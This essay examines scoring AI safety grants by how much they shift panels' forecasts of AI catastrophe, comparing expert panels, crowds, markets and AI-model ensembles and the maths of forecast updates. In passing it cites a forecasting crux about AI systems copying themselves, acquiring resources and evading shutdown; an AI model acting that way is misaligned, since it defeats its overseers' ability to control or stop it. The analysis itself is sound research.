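# Judging AI safety work by how much it changes forecasts of catastrophe

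## Why forecasts are proposed as a score for safety work, and how the score is computed

AI safety work is research, advocacy and funding meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a disaster. No disaster on the scale that most concerns the field has happened yet, so funders have trouble telling which projects succeed. One proposal is to score a project by how much it changes forecasts. If informed forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6.0% before a project and 5.7% after it, the project gets credit for the 0.3-percentage-point drop.

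Managers of a vaccine programme don't need forecasts to measure its effect. They can compare cases in districts that received the vaccine with cases in districts that did not, and within a year or two they know roughly how many infections they prevented. A safety grant aims to prevent an event that people could observe at most once. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 6% and a grant lowers it to 5.9%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 94% either way, so avoiding it would be almost no evidence that the grant worked, and a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that it failed.

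*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), an essay written several years before it was posted, considers ten ways to estimate what such funding achieves. It rules out randomised trials because nobody can start several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends studying narrower quantities instead, such as the chance that essential functions survive or recover after a specified disruption. Researchers can measure these, but estimating the overall risk from them still requires assumptions about conditions that nobody has observed. NunoSempere says that in practice grant evaluators mostly rely on expert intuition, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances a good deal of AI safety research, spent around an hour on each grant.

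### Catastrophe forecasts and how to combine them

A catastrophe forecast is a stated probability that AI causes a defined disaster by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a current example. On the institute's AIRO dashboard, four leading AI models estimate the chance of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. In September 2026, their combined estimate was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. A few months earlier, the institute's panel of human experts gave 2% by 2050 on a similar question.

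A panel is any group of people or models whose combined forecast serves as the measure. The result depends on how the forecasts are combined. AIRO takes the median, the middle value when the forecasts are put in order. Its four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, with a median of 6%. With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two, so the mean of all four is about 5.25%. Using the mean instead of the median would therefore lower the headline figure by about three quarters of a point, more than twice the improvement in the opening example. Using the same method before and after a project removes most of this problem, but the choice of method can still affect the measured change. If the lowest model's forecast dropped from 1.5% to 0.5%, the mean would fall by a quarter of a point and the median would stay the same.

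Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 6 cents implies a probability of about 6%. Traders get their money at resolution, when someone settles the question and can score the forecasts. This makes markets awkward for forecasting catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that long-horizon questions tie up a trader's capital for decades, and the forum post *Futarchy fix* raises the more basic objection that nobody can collect on a bet after everyone is dead. A trader who thinks extinction is likely therefore has little reason to buy. This is probably one reason most of the figures in this debate come from polls and panels rather than market prices.

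### The two scores

The forecast shift is the forecast after an intervention becomes known minus the forecast before it. In the opening example,

$$5.7\% - 6.0\% = -0.3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A change from 5% to 4% is a fall of one percentage point but also a 20% reduction, so it helps to state the unit. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the shift discussed earlier, a fall of 0.3 percentage points, is 30 basis points.

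The with-and-without difference needs no waiting. It uses conditional forecasts, probabilities stated on the assumption that some other event occurs. AIRO already collects some: when each model assumed that AI capabilities six months ahead would reach the 75th percentile of its own expectations, its forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a combined factor of 1.42. To score a grant, the panel makes two forecasts on the same day, one assuming that the grant happens and one assuming that it does not. If the answers are 5.9% and 6%,

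$$5.9\% - 6.0\% = -0.1 \text{ percentage points,}$$

or a fall of 10 basis points. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed the same quantity as a measure of policies. They call it Absolute Risk Mitigation and turn the sign round, so that a policy which lowers risk gets a positive number.

Even a perfectly consistent panel will usually give different values for the two scores, because it may have expected the grant already. Say it thought the grant had an even chance of going ahead. Its forecast beforehand was then 5.95%, halfway between 6% and 5.9%, and the announcement moves it by only 5 basis points. Had the panel been 90% sure of the grant, the announcement would move it by a single basis point. In general, if *p* is the chance the panel gave to the grant and nothing else has happened in the meantime,

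$$\text{forecast shift} = (1 - p) \times \text{with-and-without difference.}$$

Something else nearly always has happened in the meantime, of course, and a before-and-after comparison picks that up too.

A funder would like to know the causal effect on risk, meaning how much the intervention itself changes the probability of catastrophe with everything else held constant. Neither score is defined as that effect. Karger and colleagues try to get closer to it by asking forecasters to imagine that a policy takes effect immediately, all else constant, so that they don't have to guess when or why a government would adopt it. But this makes the question purely hypothetical, and no later event can settle it. Ordinary conditional forecasts have a milder version of the same problem. The grant either happens or does not, so at most one of the two forecasts is ever resolved, and nobody can check the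 difference between them.

Karger and colleagues think absolute differences in risk should be compared, because halving a 1-in-1,000 threat (a gain of 5 basis points) is worth more than halving a 1-in-100,000 threat (a twentieth of a basis point). They then divide the difference by cost, but warn that ranking policies per dollar can mislead. For example, if a $1 million policy cuts risk by 1 point and a $100 million policy cuts it by 2, the first is far more efficient, but a government that has $100 million to spend and can pick only one policy should pick the second.

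For a disaster that kills 10% of 8 billion people, one basis point of risk corresponds to 80,000 expected deaths, so people who fund this work have tried to put a price on reducing it. The figures NunoSempere collected include one forum user's gut estimate of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point and a figure of $20 billion from Open Philanthropy, a large funder. NunoSempere's own model of technical AI safety research gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, which is too wide to be much use as a price. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* makes similar estimates for careers, in units of one in a million. Under one of its models, the median safety professional averts 31 of these units, or about a third of a basis point. These estimates all come from individual modelling rather than a panel's forecast.

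The figures still give a sense of scale. At $100 million per basis point, a $500,000 grant buys one two-hundredth of a basis point. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of AIRO gives no figure finer than one basis point. The grant in the example above, at 10 basis points, has a much larger effect than a real grant would.

### The case for the score

The strongest reason to score safety work by forecasts is that they put different kinds of work on a common scale. A funder may have to choose between an interpretability project (research into the inner workings of AI models), a campaign for a licensing law and a fellowship for students. Counts of papers, votes and graduates can't be converted into one another. In principle, all three projects can be measured by how much they change the probability of catastrophe, which is also what the funder cares about.

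The score is also available early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents conditional forecasts as a way to study how policy interventions affect catastrophic risk, and AIRO runs every week. If a programme has changed nobody's estimate, a funder can find out within a month and change course, rather than waiting until 2050, when it would be too late.

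A panel judges the work, rather than the grantee. It can include superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions, who have no stake in the project. Even they have little reason to take care over long-range questions, since decades pass before anyone finds out who was right. Karger and colleagues address this with a method they call Reciprocal Scoring. Organisers split skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median forecast, which gives the teams feedback within days. If the teams cannot collude, and each expects the other to look for the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth too. Earlier experiments by Karger and others found that forecasts made this way were often as accurate as forecasts scored against real events. Those experiments used questions that resolved,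 however, and the 2022 proposal concedes that two teams may agree because they share a mistake.

Funders already act on beliefs about how much a project lowers risk, but they mostly leave those beliefs unstated. If a named panel states a forecast instead, others can at least challenge it.

### Whether it measures the right thing

The value of the score depends first on whether shifts in forecasts track causal effects on risk, since forecasts can change for many other reasons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in which Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from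 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, because respondents chose among seven broad ranges.

The talk raised listeners' forecasts of catastrophe by 6 points by the mean and 20 by the median, so a mechanical application of the score would count it as harmful. But an hour of conversation could not plausibly have made catastrophe that much likelier. The listeners heard arguments and changed their minds. Soares presumably hopes that worried listeners will help reduce the danger, but the survey could not have measured that benefit because it told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The result also depended heavily on who was in the audience. People who knew a little about the subject raised their forecasts by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of 4, with only two of them changing their answers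 at all. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other audiences, but the score would still count any talk that raised listeners' forecasts as harmful.

A researcher whose income depends on a panel's forecast can make AI safer or make the panel feel safer, and the second is often easier. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, lists among its main risks that predictions become distorted when they are used as targets. Karger and colleagues suggest rewarding persuasion only when it improves accuracy. If an explanation moves a reader from 60% to 70%, its author gains credit if the event happens, because the reader's squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and loses credit if it doesn't, because the error rises from 0.36 to 0.49. This works well for questions that resolve next year, but the catastrophe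 forecast has no answer to check against, which is why people turned to forecasts in the first place.

### What people have proposed and tried

In November 2021, joshcmorrison had already suggested mechanisms that target a reliable forecast as a proxy for the change one wants, in a comment on NunoSempere's *Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation* (2021). The comment also raised the worry that people would game any forecast tied to an important outcome. The fullest design for computing the score is Karger and colleagues' plan for Risk-Mitigation Tournaments, in which teams estimate how far each policy would reduce a catastrophic risk. However, it pays forecasters for good estimates, not the people who reduce the risk.

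Several projects have tried parts of this method. The Worldview Prize of the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered money for arguments that changed estimates of AI risk in either direction. The company FutureSearch has used AI to forecast what open grant proposals would achieve with and without a donation, but it forecast uptake by outsiders rather than catastrophe. In September 2025 the start-up Geodesic set up conditional prediction markets, described in *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, to choose its research projects. Traders bet on how many upvotes, papers and citations each project would get if selected. Geodesic would run the projects with the best predictions, and bets on the rest would be cancelled. *Quick proposal* would have gone further by ranking grants by the difference in some metric with and without funding, perhaps divided by the size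 of the grant, but its author had no plan to run it and never settled on a metric.

No known scheme has paid for a measured fall in a catastrophe forecast, even as a trial. The closest payment schemes are impact markets, in which investors back a project early and a later funder buys the credit if it turns out well. A founder of one such market, commenting on *Retroactive funding for alignment*, describes a version that pays out if humanity has survived another year, or has survived the arrival of human-level AI. This rewards survival itself rather than a change in a forecast. The founder's team spent about two years trying to launch something similar, but could not find funders to buy the credits after FTX collapsed. *What happened to impact markets?*, from Manifund, a charitable funding platform founded to make these markets work, still calls them the best known way to coordinate philanthropy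 at scale, but concedes that small trials did not justify the added complication. Nobody signed up when its author offered a session on the subject at a conference attended by several of the idea's early supporters.

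## Whose forecast is used, and how far it can serve as a gauge

Anyone who wanted to pay for reductions in the forecast probability of catastrophe would first have to choose whose forecast to use. The options are open crowds, panels of AI experts, superforecasters and ensembles of AI models. Their estimates of the risk differ widely, and some update daily while others take weeks and need funding.

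### Open crowds and human panels

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, earn points for accuracy and revise an answer at any time. A funder can therefore look up the crowd's current forecast on any day for free. But few people answer the questions on catastrophe, and those questions don't always cover what a funder wants to know. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 people put a 25% chance on AI being the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. To get the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, a funder would have to multiply that 25% by the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, which comes from a separate question with a different set of forecasters.

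Forecasts from small crowds are also unstable. Another question in the series asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would cut the human population by at least 95%. Metaculus showed 57% when 230 people had answered and 45% when 241 had. Some of the earlier forecasters may also have changed their minds, but a forecast that drops 12 points while adding 11 forecasters is a poor basis for paying anyone. On a more extreme question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), 76 forecasters give 2%.

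Expert panels avoid some of this because the organisers choose the members and survey them repeatedly. The largest regular one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe, which *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

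The institute asked for the forecast under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians and those of the AIRO dashboard, which uses a similar definition.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
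|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute describes the gap between the slow and rapid progress scenarios as roughly fivefold. That's right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the gap is more than twelvefold. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast the panel expects AI to improve. If the experts moved 10 points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, their forecast for 2050 would rise by about 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 percentage points. This is approximate, because medians don't average neatly. A shift that size would hide the effect of a grant that changed the forecast by 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), which is already a very generous assumption.

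The definition of the disaster matters even more. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and members of the public 35%. The experts thought this smaller disaster about thirty times as likely as the larger one. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and the experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Work to protect power grids from cyberattacks could plausibly lower these forecasts a good deal but barely change the forecast for a disaster that kills 10% of humanity. In their written explanations, LEAP's forecasters disagreed about how smaller disasters might lead to one that large, and some expected the smaller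 ones to provoke protective laws before anything reached the 10% threshold.

Superforecasters have the best record on ordinary questions, but they are expensive to consult. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that a commissioned forecast costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A funder could afford that at the start and end of a large programme but not for every grant. Hadshar gives comparable estimates from 2022 of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100: 2.13% among superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 12% among its domain experts and 3.99% on Metaculus.

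Four years after experts in the 2022 tournament forecast 12%, LEAP's experts forecast 5% for the same date. Most of this 7-point drop could come from asking different people, since the two projects recruited their experts separately, so the difference should not be credited to safety work. A usable score needs the same panel before and after, or at least an estimate of how much the change of members contributed.

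Track records don't settle which group to use, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, even though their forecasts of catastrophe had differed almost sixfold.

### Ensembles of AI models

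AIRO replaces the panel of people with four AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute picks the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and allows one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute, each model chooses its own web searches every week, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

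Asking an AI forecaster is much cheaper than asking people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports putting a question about curing the common cold to a commercial AI forecaster, which gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. At that price a funder could ask about hundreds of grants. The models also don't tire, and an organiser can put the same question to the same model again without its last answer affecting the next, whereas a person would remember it.

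But the panel has only four models, and a stronger new model can displace one of them. At launch, GPT-6 Astra gave the highest forecast for 2050 and Opus 5 the lowest. If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 had replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would have dropped from 6% to somewhere between 3% and 3.75%, even though no model had changed its forecast and the world was no safer.

The published figure was 6% on 10 September 2026. Six weeks later, Harford (2026) gave it as less than 5% in the column *The problem with P(doom)*. New panel members, fresh news and noise could all explain a drop of that size, and six weeks of safety work is an unlikely cause. Two of the four models on the launch panel came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests. The conduct of these two companies is also part of what the models have to forecast.

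The case for trusting AI models at all rests on their accuracy on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Cassi's system is more specialised than the general models on AIRO because it generates sub-questions, searches for recent material and then combines several models.

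Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would do on later ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams beat individuals. It also cites an older result that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices included in its questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 ForecastBench entrants, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the market price they were shown, and 442 did worse. This matters for forecasts of catastrophe because there is no good market price to copy.

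A newer comparison answers part of the objection. Each season, Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI systems on new questions. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads there as evidence for its side, and in the second quarter of 2025 they led by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was down to 0.26 points against a team of the ten best systems, far too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 systems lost by about 12 points, so it matters how an organiser picks the members. AIRO picks them for general ability, which may or may not be the best guide to forecasting ability.

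Researchers had claimed parity before, but *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts those studies because they tested models on questions that had already resolved, and the answers can leak into the test. The live competitions are better evidence, and they have changed some minds. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (He has been working with an AI forecasting company.)

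On questions about the next few months, then, leading AI systems are roughly as good as the best people, but that doesn't show they are good at forecasting a catastrophe by 2050. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. The writer's own movement had recently put much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, and admitted that this looked bad. A funder who plans to use AI forecasts as a score would need to decide beforehand whether to accept unwelcome forecasts like these.

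### Two panels and the same project

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied whether long discussion would bring together two groups with opposing views on AI risk, 22 people in all (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were domain experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

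The groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This is much worse than the death of 10% of people, so the figures aren't directly comparable with LEAP's. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap.

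Many participants said that the arguments in the project hadn't caused their revisions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That attention could actually reduce the risk if it leads to better precautions. But it arose outside the project, and a funder who compared forecasts from before and after would have credited the decreases to eight weeks of discussion.

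The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, short-run questions whose answers would change their view of the long-run risk. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find, before 2030, that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points out of 22.7. Another informative crux, for both groups, was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a trusted peer's revision as a sign of new evidence. So one piece of news may change a panel's forecast twice, first directly and then as members see one another's revisions.

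Suppose both groups believe that a new safety programme cuts the risk by a tenth. The concerned group's forecast drops from 20% to 18%, so the programme gets credit for 2 percentage points. The sceptics' forecast drops from 0.12% to 0.108%, so it gets credit for 0.012 points. The first credit is about 170 times the second, though both groups agree on how well the programme works. At $100 million per basis point, the low end of one estimate that NunoSempere collected, the programme is worth $20 billion to a funder who relies on the concerned group and $120 million to one who relies on the sceptics.

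Averaging the two groups doesn't help much. The mean of their medians falls by about one point, and more than 99% of that fall comes from the concerned group. A grantee who could choose the judges would therefore favour the concerned group over the sceptics, because its forecast moves more.

One possible repair is to score proportional changes. Both groups then give the programme a 10% reduction, and the disagreement about the level of risk drops out. Another is to score changes in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are

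$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The concerned group's log-odds fall by 0.130 and the sceptics' by 0.105. The 170-fold difference shrinks to about 23%.

A funder who wants to reward risk reduction should score proportional changes in the forecast, because a programme that removes a tenth of whatever risk exists then gets the same score from every panel. Log-odds are better suited to scoring new information. By Bayes' rule, people who agree on how strongly a piece of evidence favours one answer should all move by the same amount in log-odds, wherever they started. For forecasts of 1% or less, the choice of scale makes hardly any difference.

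Neither the absolute nor the proportional scale meets all of a funder's needs. Karger and colleagues prefer absolute differences because a large proportional cut in a negligible risk is worth little, and that reason still holds. As long as one panel judges all the projects from the same starting forecast, both scales rank them in the same order. But a funder deciding how much to pay, or whether to spend the money on pandemics instead, has to convert the proportional change into percentage points, which requires choosing between 20% and 0.12% as the starting forecast.

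Measuring change proportionally also magnifies small movements in small forecasts. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's forecast fell by a fifth, from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%. The first change is 250 times the second in percentage points, but on a proportional scale they are equal and opposite, so the combined score for those two months would be about zero. The sceptics' forecast is probably not precise enough to justify letting a rise of 0.02 percentage points cancel a fall of 5.

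The groups may also disagree about how effective the work is. The concerned participants' best cruxes mostly involved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and research on it. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. An advance in alignment research could therefore cut the first group's forecast by a tenth and leave the second's unchanged, and no change of scale would make those results agree. It seems better to publish the proportional change for each panel separately and let the funder state openly which starting risk it uses to set a price.

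The concerned group and the sceptics disagree partly about timing. They gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Any score with a 2100 deadline gives the same credit for delaying a disaster from 2090 to 2110 as for preventing it.

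### The argument that the numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to all the estimates, not just those of one panel. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways: from past cases, from a theory of how the event comes about, or from a good record on other forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

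Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because they have thousands of similar drivers to count, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from theory because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how frequency falls with size and roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has equations like these for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

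The remaining evidence is forecasters' track records, which are of little use for judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other never goes below 1%, and so overestimates every event less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show that the first forecaster is better.

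Call the floor *ε*. The two forecasters differ only on events rarer than *ε*, which make up a fraction *ε* of the total. On those events, the exact forecaster's advantage under the logarithmic score (a standard measure of accuracy) is about *ε*, so the average advantage over all events is about *ε*². Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. Over *N* events, the average score therefore has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*). The advantage becomes visible only when this is much smaller than *ε*², which requires

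$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{4}} = 100 \text{ million forecasts.}$$

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the advantage is only about *ε*³, and the answer is around a trillion. All the LEAP and AIRO figures for 2030 are at or below 1%. No realistic record of ordinary forecasts could show whether the people or models who made them overestimate risks of that size by a factor of ten.

They also expect the forecasts of catastrophe to be too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Combining many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

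One reader replies in a comment on the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions on AI are, as they put it, likely to increase it. This is fair, but it supports caution about both conclusions and doesn't make the forecasts more credible.

The essay is also narrower than its title may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of these probabilities by governments, which owe the public a justification when they limit people's freedom. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander that probabilities for unique events are legitimate in principle. A charitable foundation choosing between grants is closer to a private decision maker than to a regulator.

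They do accept some AI forecasting. They favour questions about milestones and measurable effects, where forecasters can build a relevant record, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced LEAP. Harford makes a related point about AIRO, whose forecasts include losses of money and life far short of catastrophe. People can observe those losses, and we might learn something about the larger risks from them. This would be a weak version of what astronomers do with small asteroids, because physics connects small impacts to large ones, while a $1 billion cyberattack and the loss of control over an AI system may have little in common.

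EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. The forecasts looked ahead by hours to years, so the study mostly supports trusting crowds over horizons that a catastrophe score wouldn't use.

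For scoring projects, the best reply may be that a panel only has to get the proportional change in risk right, not the level. A panel that overestimates the risk by a constant factor would still do this, just as a bathroom scale that reads 10% too high still shows the correct percentage of weight lost. But a panel is no use for scoring unless its forecasts respond to real changes in risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that they do. They think there is so little evidence about AI extinction that forecasters mostly keep the beliefs they started with. The 2023 project gives them some support, since 22 people spent two months on the question and disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

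Another of the essay's readers raises a problem that better data wouldn't solve. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone was certain that engineers would deflect it. The forecast of extinction would be close to zero, yet the deflection programme would be extremely valuable. Forecasts of AI catastrophe likewise reflect whatever safety work the panel expects. One can at least imagine the asteroid risk without human effort, but without human effort there would be no AI. Developers also make their systems more reliable to sell them, so it isn't clear which work to subtract to get a baseline.

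### Paying for careful answers to questions that never resolve

The 2023 project's definition of catastrophe includes a human population that stays below one million for at least a million years. The Metaculus question on a 95% fall in population opened in 2019 and should resolve in June 2101. Because both take so long to settle, forecasters will get little reward for getting either right.

Scoring can even give forecasters an incentive to misreport the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind does best to report the high end of it. But this assumes that someone will be alive to score the forecast. After an extinction no one would be, so a forecaster who cares only about points should answer close to zero on a question about it.

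Even a question that resolved tomorrow would give people little reason to notice a typical project. If a forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected cost of the misreport under the Brier score is

$$(p-q)^2.$$

A forecaster who thinks a grant has cut the risk from 6% to 5.9% has little incentive to update an old forecast. Leaving it at 6% adds only 0.001², or one millionth, to the expected squared error. If a sponsor fined forecasters $1 million times their squared error, updating would save this forecaster an expected $1. Real grants have far smaller effects on the risk, and the incentive shrinks with the square of the effect.

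Reciprocal scoring judges teams on how well they predict each other's median, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor accept its successes on ordinary questions but doubt that it works for AI extinction, because it assumes that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth and that there is no easier way to guess what the other group will say. With little evidence to study, effort may not help. And once an organiser has published a median, everyone can start from it and adjust slightly. Forecasts would then bunch together from one round to the next, and the agreement would look like growing knowledge.

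Forecasts made this way can also miss the effect of little-known safety work. Suppose everyone on the other team gave 2% last time, and a project few people know about has since halved the risk. A forecaster who has studied the project believes the risk is now 1%. If she expects fewer than half of the other team to have heard of it, she should still answer 2%, because their median will still be 2%. Organisers can get round this by giving every forecaster the same description of the project before they answer, but the forecasts would then depend a good deal on who wrote the description.

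## What a change in a forecast contains

Even a well-informed panel can lower its forecast after a project that did nothing and raise it after one that did a lot of good. Up to four things move the forecast at once. The project may change the risk itself. It may also reveal how dangerous the world already was. Somebody may offer an argument that makes forecasters read old evidence differently. Whatever is left is noise, including the effect of people joining or leaving the panel. As a sum,

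$$\text{shift} = \text{causal effect} + \text{news} + \text{argument} + \text{noise.}$$

Only the causal effect is a reduction in risk, and the forecast reflects it only as far as the panel recognises it. A funder sees only the total change, so to learn about the causal effect from it, the funder needs a reason to think the other parts are small or cancel out. There is such a reason for news, but it holds only under certain conditions.

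### The rule on expected changes

A coherent forecaster cannot expect, on average, to end up with a higher or lower forecast than today's. Suppose she is waiting to hear whether a test finds some danger, and call that finding *F*. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(F)\,P(\text{catastrophe}\mid F) + P(\text{not }F)\,P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{not }F).$$

The left side is her present forecast. The two conditional probabilities on the right are the forecasts she will hold after each possible result. Her present forecast is therefore the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely each result is. If it weren't, she would already know something that her forecast leaves out, and she should change her forecast now.

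*Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that a likely small move in one direction has to balance an unlikely large move in the other. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median sceptic in the 2023 project on AI risk saw a 1% chance that evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. After such a finding, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. To keep the average at 0.1%, the forecast has to fall to about 0.091% if evaluators don't find this. So a sceptic with these views is 99% sure that the forecast will fall, but only by about 0.009 percentage points. The researchers asked participants for their forecast after a "yes" and used the same arithmetic to calculate the one after a "no".

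Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI risk, says people often misread the rule as meaning that you can never predict which way a forecast will probably move. In one of his examples, you are in a boat on a river and are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, you will see a sign to that effect after one mile. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of killing you, so your chance of dying is now 8%. After a mile, you will probably have seen no sign, and your chance of dying will have risen to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that you will have seen the sign and it will have dropped to zero, so the average is still 8%.

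Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI have this shape. Someone who expects very powerful AI to arrive and turn out fine should expect to worry more as it gets closer. The forecast will probably rise during a safety project that runs in those years, even if the project works. But under the rule, a forecaster should never assign more than a 1-in-*x* chance to her forecast growing *x*-fold, so if her forecast is 6%, she can give at most even odds to it ever reaching 12%.

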